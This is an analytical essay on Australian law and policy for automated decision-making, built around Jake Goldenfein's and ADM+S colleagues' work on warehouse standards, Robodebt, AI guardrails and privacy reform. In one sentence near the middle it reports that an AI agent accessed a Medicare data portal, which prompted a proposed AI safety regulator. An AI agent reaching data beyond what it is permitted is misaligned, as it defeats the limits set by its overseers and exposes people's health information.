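Adams-Prassl (2025), an Oxford labour lawyer, asks in *Should we ban automated decision-making?* whether a right to a human decision should exist at all. He does so even though his team's blueprint for regulating algorithms at work shares several elements with the directive, which the EU has since enacted. Goldenfein's later argument that human oversight mostly serves managers supports the same doubt, and is hard to square with the 2023 paper's praise for a right to human intervention. But that paper already warned of "tokenistic" humans in the loop, and the case for consulting workers doesn't depend on humans deciding better than machines, since workers might want a say over an accurate system too.

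The more practical worry is that consultation won't change anything. The right to be consulted does not give workers a veto, and the proposed directive did not deal with algorithms that vary pay between workers. It also reserved social dialogue for platform workers with employee status, leaving the rest to rely on Article 22. Clifford and colleagues themselves say that consultation might merely "smooth over the antagonisms" between platforms and workers. In labour research, *AI, Algorithmic Management, and Workers' Representatives* (2026) compares employers' duties to consult about these systems in fifteen European countries, alongside recent EU court rulings on workers' individual rights to challenge automated decisions.

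### How Australian employers won the right to set the pace

Australia had already tried consultation over workplace software, with discouraging results. An engineered standard is the time a trained worker should take to do a task by a prescribed method. If the standard for collecting a supermarket's order from the shelves is 20 minutes and a worker takes 25, she has worked at 80 per cent. The idea goes back to Frederick Winslow Taylor's stopwatch studies in the early twentieth century. American consultants later combined it with software that times each order as the worker completes it.

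In *When algorithmic management was new* (O'Neill, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), Goldenfein and his four co-authors argue that the arrival of these standards in Australian grocery warehouses in the late 1980s and early 1990s created the conditions in which algorithmic management later flourished. They connect the standards' arrival with a crisis in Australia's industrial relations system during the Accord, a series of agreements between the Labor government and the unions on wages and social policy. They see the introduction of the standards as a decisive break that brought a new way of managing and talking about warehouse work as well as new equipment.

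Employers had what Australians call managerial prerogative, the power to run the business as they see fit. Industrial tribunals could impose settlements on wages and conditions, but traditionally left the organisation of work and the choice of technology to management unless a serious dispute broke out. Such a dispute broke out in New South Wales, where the warehouse workers' union refused to accept engineered standards. After violent confrontations at several warehouses, the state government set up an inquiry by its industrial tribunal in late 1994.

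The inquiry arguably had the power to stop the standards, but in March 1996 it accepted that employers could measure workers and set them targets, so long as the standards were fair, safe and allowed for human variation. It also recommended regular audits and consultation with the union, without setting a timetable or making anything binding. One company, Franklins, later agreed not to dismiss anyone merely for missing a target, but others conceded much less. In 1998 the tribunal let another grocery company, Davids, tie promotion to performance against the standards, and in 2000 it upheld the company's dismissal of two union delegates for failing to meet them. Both had given evidence against the standards to the inquiry, and one, who had worked there for nearly twenty years, was reaching 70 to 80 per cent of the standard.

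The word "decisive" may overstate the importance of the early 1990s. Supermarket chains in many countries adopted the same American systems, so Australian warehouses might have ended up with them whatever the tribunals did. The employers' early victory also didn't determine how strictly they would use the standards. Lauren Kate Kelly, one of Goldenfein's co-authors, described a much harsher use of them in InDaily's *Why Woolworths warehouse workers can't sleep at night* (2024). Woolworths had long treated 100 per cent as a goal, but in early 2024 it introduced a programme under which workers said they could face discipline for falling below it. Some told Kelly, who has worked with their union, that they didn't know what they had to do to reach it. The company said the programme was flexible and made exemptions for pregnancy, disability and injury.

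More than 1,500 workers at four Woolworths distribution centres went on strike on 21 November 2024, partly over the programme, and the company put the cost of the strike at $140 million, according to Information Age's *Woolies workers claim victory over AI surveillance*. *Woolworths & Lineage Warehouse Workers Save Christmas*, from the union-side site OHS Reps, reports that the settlement ended automatic discipline for falling short of the target. The workers got roughly what a right of social dialogue is supposed to provide, but through a strike that emptied shelves. Gig workers would find that much harder because they are scattered and easily replaced. This is a reason to give them a legal right to be consulted, but also to doubt that consultation would be enough.

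### Facial recognition and images for machines

Goldenfein takes the criticism of privacy law further in a sole-authored paper, *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* (2024). He argues that privacy concepts become harder to apply consistently as people learn more about how companies build the technology and where the images come from. He attributes this to the law treating a photograph as a picture of somebody for other people to look at. The photographs behind facial recognition are "operational images", material for a chain of automated steps that may never involve a viewer.

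A man might appear in a photograph of a public fun run. The picture reveals nothing private, and he may be happy for anyone to see it. A company could copy it from the web along with millions of others and use software to convert each face into a string of numbers. A shop could then use its camera to check whether a customer's face produces similar numbers. The company may also use the photograph to train software that recognises other people, who have no say in whether he consents. Asking whether the picture exposed him, or whether he agreed to its publication, leaves out most of what was done with it.

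A data protection lawyer could answer that the GDPR already covers this. Its general rules apply while a company is gathering pictures, and a regulator willing to enforce them against mass copying could do a good deal without a new theory of images. The GDPR's special restrictions on biometric data may not apply at that stage, because an ordinary photograph counts as biometric data only once somebody processes the facial measurements in it to identify a person.

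## Submissions on government automation and AI regulation

Australian privacy law gives people less protection than the GDPR and has no counterpart to Article 22. Tighter limits on automated decisions would require legislation, and since 2023 Goldenfein has joined colleagues in several submissions urging the government to introduce it. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, led two of them. Both include a note that each author does not necessarily agree with every point, and neither identifies which parts are Goldenfein's.

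### Why an AI law would miss Robodebt

In June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked the public how Australia should make AI safe and responsible. Its discussion paper outlined an approach with three risk levels, in which organisations would have to take more precautions with riskier systems. *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues, 2023) gave this approach qualified support. Goldenfein was one of its 28 authors.

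They objected to building the law around AI. Robodebt used technology that was decades old, so a law limited to AI would not have covered it. Such a law also gives organisations a reason to claim that their software isn't AI, which the authors say has happened with an assurance framework in New South Wales. If one agency used machine learning to pick welfare recipients for investigation and another used a spreadsheet formula, only the first would have to assess the risks, even though the recipients would have the same things to lose.

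Weatherall and colleagues would regulate activities, decisions and outcomes instead. They define ADM broadly enough to include software that only recommends a decision or gathers some of the facts. This also covers a lot of harmless office software, so the law's effect depends heavily on how it separates serious uses from trivial ones.

This is difficult because the organisation that knows a system best may have a reason to understate its risk. The authors suggest requiring organisations to publish some of their assessments, or giving each kind of system a default risk level that applies unless a system's owner shows that it is safer. They also doubt that "reversible" harm should count as minor. An agency can restore a benefit it stopped by mistake, but by then the recipient may have missed the rent and lost her home.

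The submission is most persuasive on enforcement. If a law requires companies to identify and reduce risks, the authors write, there must be "some kind of 'or what?'" In Australia, a person who believes a company has discriminated against them or breached their privacy generally has to go first to a regulator, which may decline the complaint or try to settle it by mediation. Suppose a faulty program overcharges 100,000 customers by $20 each, or $2 million in total. No customer would hire a lawyer to recover $20. If 50 people complain and the company refunds them, it has paid $1,000 and has little reason to fix the program. Mediation also produces no court ruling that later complainants can rely on.

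The authors therefore want class actions, individual rights to sue, a right for competitors and advocacy groups to bring cases, and regulators who can investigate on their own initiative. They also suggest compensation for people who are harmed after an organisation skips a proper risk assessment. Because a victim would struggle to prove that the missing assessment caused the harm, the authors would put the burden of proof on whoever runs the system, whereas Robodebt put it on citizens.

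Weatherall and colleagues argue that businesses need not fear a flood of lawsuits, because litigation will always be hard, expensive and probably rare, but that the possibility of being sued still changes incentives. The Robodebt class action suggests a limit to this argument, because the court approved its settlement in 2021, after the scheme had closed. Lawsuits can compensate people but often come too late to prevent the harm, so Weatherall and colleagues also want organisations to have obligations before they release a system.

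In 2023, the group warned that a human in the loop can increase or obscure a system's problems. Goldenfein's chapter on human oversight appeared three years later.

The government published an interim response in January 2024, after receiving more than 500 submissions. Campbell (2024) reports in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* that the response cited the centre's submission and drew on it for a diagram of the harms that can arise at each stage of an AI system's life.

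### Guardrails for high-risk AI

The government then appointed an expert group to work on binding rules. Its members included Weatherall and two other researchers from the centre, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten "guardrails", steps that developers and users of high-risk AI would have to take to prevent harm, including testing, risk management and data governance. For instance, a company selling software that ranks job applicants might have to test it for bias before an employer could use it.

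In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), Angus, Bailo and colleagues, including Goldenfein, supported the plan. They argued that most Australian laws provide a remedy after a breach but don't explicitly require organisations to reduce risks in advance. They asked for an AI Act covering the whole economy, perhaps with stricter rules for government that could start immediately. Because the technology changes quickly, they wanted the government to be able to update the details, including the list of high-risk systems, through binding instruments rather than a new Act each time. They also proposed a central AI body to keep the system up to date and impose the guardrails across the public sector.

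The group's support for an AI Act is odd after the 2023 submission, since Robodebt might have fallen outside this law too. Angus and colleagues call the guardrails an important step but not a complete answer, so they may have supported an imperfect law because no better one was on offer.

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, was more worried about overregulation. Its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High Risk AI Settings* (2024) warned that strict rules for general-purpose AI, which people can adapt to many tasks, could stifle innovation and burden low-risk uses such as customer service chatbots. It suggested whitelisting uses that serve the public good and excluding cybersecurity from the high-risk category.

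Both sides think that risk depends on what people use a system for, but they draw different conclusions. Weatherall and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the developer of a general-purpose model may be the only company able to fix a fault such as bias, even if it never deals with the people the fault harms. In that case, a rule aimed only at the final use would give the duty to a company that can't fix the problem. A security program can do serious harm by wrongly locking someone out of her bank account, but the whitelist's blanket exemption would cover it along with the harmless ones. Under a default risk level, its owner would have to show that it was safe.

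The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) was closer to the centre's position. The council, which represents the legal profession, called the government's paper "thoughtfully prepared" and accepted its premise that existing law may not adequately remedy some of the harms.

The government has not legislated the guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan, describes narrower measures such as online safety codes and a review of AI regulation in healthcare. The five areas of work that ministers set out in July 2026, in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, do not include the guardrails. They are a duty of care for digital services, privacy, workplace safety, consumer protection, and automated decisions in federal agencies. The government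 has also proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, as reported in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Its powers over other agencies would determine whether it resembles the central body that Angus and colleagues wanted.

APO's *Jake Goldenfein*, a profile in an online policy library, also lists among his work a submission opposing a more permissive approach. It responds to the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy. The commission's interim report had covered AI's potential to raise productivity and an outcomes-based privacy law. In *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, Sheard, Suzor and colleagues replied that the commission had misdescribed developments overseas and disregarded findings that Australian regulators and law reform bodies had reached after long consultation. They also cited empirical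 research that casts doubt on the promised productivity gains.

### Automation that the public can't see

In October 2024 Goldenfein and eight colleagues wrote to a parliamentary committee examining AI in the public sector. In *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues, 2024), they again argued that the technology matters less than what the government does with it. For years, the government has used software to estimate which jobseekers are likely to stay unemployed, and has used those estimates to set funding for employment services. The original tool used ordinary statistics, and the authors understand that its replacement uses machine learning. Jobseekers couldn't see how either tool worked.

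Much of this automation happens before the official decision. Software may choose which cases an officer looks at or sort people into categories that determine what help they get. But Australian administrative law mostly lets people challenge only individual, final decisions. If software wrongly classifies someone early on, that person may have no "decision" to challenge in court. This is the legal version of a question in Goldenfein's research project about where decisions happen.

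The public also can't easily tell when an agency removes human review from a decision. The authors give the hypothetical example of cameras that detect drivers using phones. A person usually checks the images now, but as the software becomes more accurate, an agency could drop the check with a simple technical change. It wouldn't need to buy a new system, and even senior officials might not notice.

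Weatherall and colleagues illustrate the problem with *O'Brien*, a 2022 case in a New South Wales tribunal. The applicant had asked the state's Department of Communities and Justice for information about how it calculated rental subsidies, and the request covered the source code of a calculator that the department had bought from a company, Northgate Public Services. The department formally decided each subsidy, but the calculator, which appeared inside the department's own software, ran on servers that Northgate controlled.

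This arrangement made disclosure difficult. Releasing the code could have put Northgate at a commercial disadvantage. If the department had openly outsourced the service, the law would have required its contract to include an immediate right of access to the relevant information. But buying software as a service did not legally count as contracting out, so the department had in practice outsourced the calculation without taking on that obligation.

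New South Wales now requires contracts to give agencies the information they need to meet their legal duties. The authors doubt that this will be enough and see the case as a reason for a more specific right to an explanation. Goldenfein's project is sceptical of explanations, but a tenant who wants to dispute her subsidy needs to know how the department calculated it, and an account of the calculation would probably help her more than the source code would.

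Weatherall and colleagues also criticised the federal government's rules for its own use of AI. In October 2024, the Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy required agencies to appoint accountable officials and publish a statement about their approach. It only "strongly recommended" staff training and asked agencies to consider keeping a register of the AI they used, so an agency could comply without finding out what AI it had. By comparison, the United States required a federal inventory, which then listed 710 uses, and Canada required structured risk assessments. They saw a high risk that the Australian government would fail in its aim of setting an example, and called for a coordinating body with the power to impose and monitor standards.

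A week later Goldenfein gave evidence to a Victorian parliamentary inquiry into workplace surveillance, both for ADM+S and as co-author of a submission by the university staff union. The submission's first recommendation was that the state's information commissioner audit universities for compliance with privacy law and receive the resources to do so, according to *ADM+S members present evidence for the Inquiry into Workplace Surveillance* (Campbell, 2024). Here too, part of the problem was that nobody was checking whether organisations followed the existing law.

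### The promised framework for government decisions

Recommendation 17.1 of the Royal Commission into Robodebt asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Recommendation 17.2 called for a body with the power to "monitor and audit" automated decision-making, covering its technical side and its fairness to the people using the services, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government promised to consider both recommendations, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

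The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. It spoke to 46 stakeholders and received more than 40 submissions, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). ADM+S announced its own submission in February 2025. Its *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025) lists seven authors, including Weatherall but not Goldenfein, so the submission is evidence only of what his colleagues think.

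They argued that the department's consultation paper concentrated too much on legislation and neglected enforcement. They wanted an independent body to monitor agencies, action against faults in whole systems as well as in single cases, and transparency requirements when agencies acquire software. As the *O'Brien* case shows, an agency that doesn't secure access to information when it buys a system may be unable to get it later.

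They also complained that the paper focused on AI. This is harder to accept, because the department's definition of ADM covers any computer program that automates a decision-making process. Their point about enforcement is stronger, because the department says it will use the responses to implement recommendation 17.1 but doesn't mention the monitoring body in 17.2.

Other respondents viewed the paper more favourably. The Law Council told the Attorney-General's Department that it was robust and thoughtful, and that a framework was "imperative" because the government relied more and more on automation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, wrote to the department that well-designed systems could improve the quality and efficiency of services. The AIIA's *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025) also described enormous potential, but acknowledged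 that Robodebt had damaged public trust and called the consultation a critical chance to address both recommendations. None of them opposed a framework, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to emphasise what automation could achieve, as the AIIA does, or who would stop a bad system, as the centre does.

That question has since become more urgent. In November 2025 the government made the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory in aged care. Human assessors collect information about an older person, and the tool uses it to classify how much support the person qualifies for. Some people who asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened received a lower classification, and the assessors couldn't override it. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, by July 2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Senate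 had passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' professional judgement rather than replace it.

The assessors were humans in the loop with no say in the outcome, which fits Goldenfein's warning that we can infer little about a person's power from that phrase. But the case also shows why people keep asking for human oversight, since an assessor who has seen how frail someone is may know something that the tool's categories leave out. It's hard to see why she should be unable to act on it.

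Another 2026 bill, on disability support, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that this would automate decisions that usually depend on human judgement and make them harder to review.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill for a mandatory framework on 7 September 2026 to hurry the government along. It would require agencies to disclose where they use ADM, provide for human oversight and override of high-risk decisions, and give people a fast right to review, according to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). She argued that a fix the government had by then accepted in aged care covered only "clearly incorrect" results. Her bill would help people who know that something has gone wrong in their own case. Under Robodebt, though,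 individual reviews left the scheme running, so the centre also wants somebody to monitor whole systems.

The government is unlikely to support Chaney's bill because it is working on its own safeguards. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said the department was still consulting to make sure its framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). That was more than three years after the Royal Commission reported. Parliament has also set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the House of Representatives approved on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

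### The new duty to disclose automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, organisations and federal agencies covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions and what kinds of decisions these are. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, gives the start date and main requirements in its *Consultation on guidance for transparency in automated decision making*.

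The duty is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect. The OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) describes it as applying to programs that "make or inform" decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or interests. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that it may cover ordinary software, even where a person makes the final decision. A company therefore can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve the software's recommendations.

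Organisations have to disclose much less. Weatherall and colleagues predicted in October 2024, when the duty was still in a bill, that general statements in a privacy policy would do little to help people understand a system or its output in a particular case. A housing department might comply by writing that it uses tenants' income and household details in software that helps to set rental subsidies. A tenant would learn that the software exists, but not how it calculated her subsidy or whether it used the correct income.

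Even a bare statement that they use ADM would be an improvement for many agencies. In January 2026 the OAIC published its findings on the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to use ADM. As iTnews reported in its July article, only four disclosed that they used it, another nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and none published guidelines or policies on how they used it. A tenant who doesn't know that a program played a part in her subsidy has no reason to ask about it, and a bare statement would at least give her one.

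The government is also consulting on more substantial changes to privacy law. The draft legislation in the Australian Government's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), released on 31 August, would raise the standard for consent and add a "fair and reasonable" test for how companies collect and use personal information. Goldenfein and McGuigan argued that better consent can't repair a privacy law built on individual choice. By that argument, the fairness test is more promising, because a regulator could find a practice unfair even if the customer had agreed to it.
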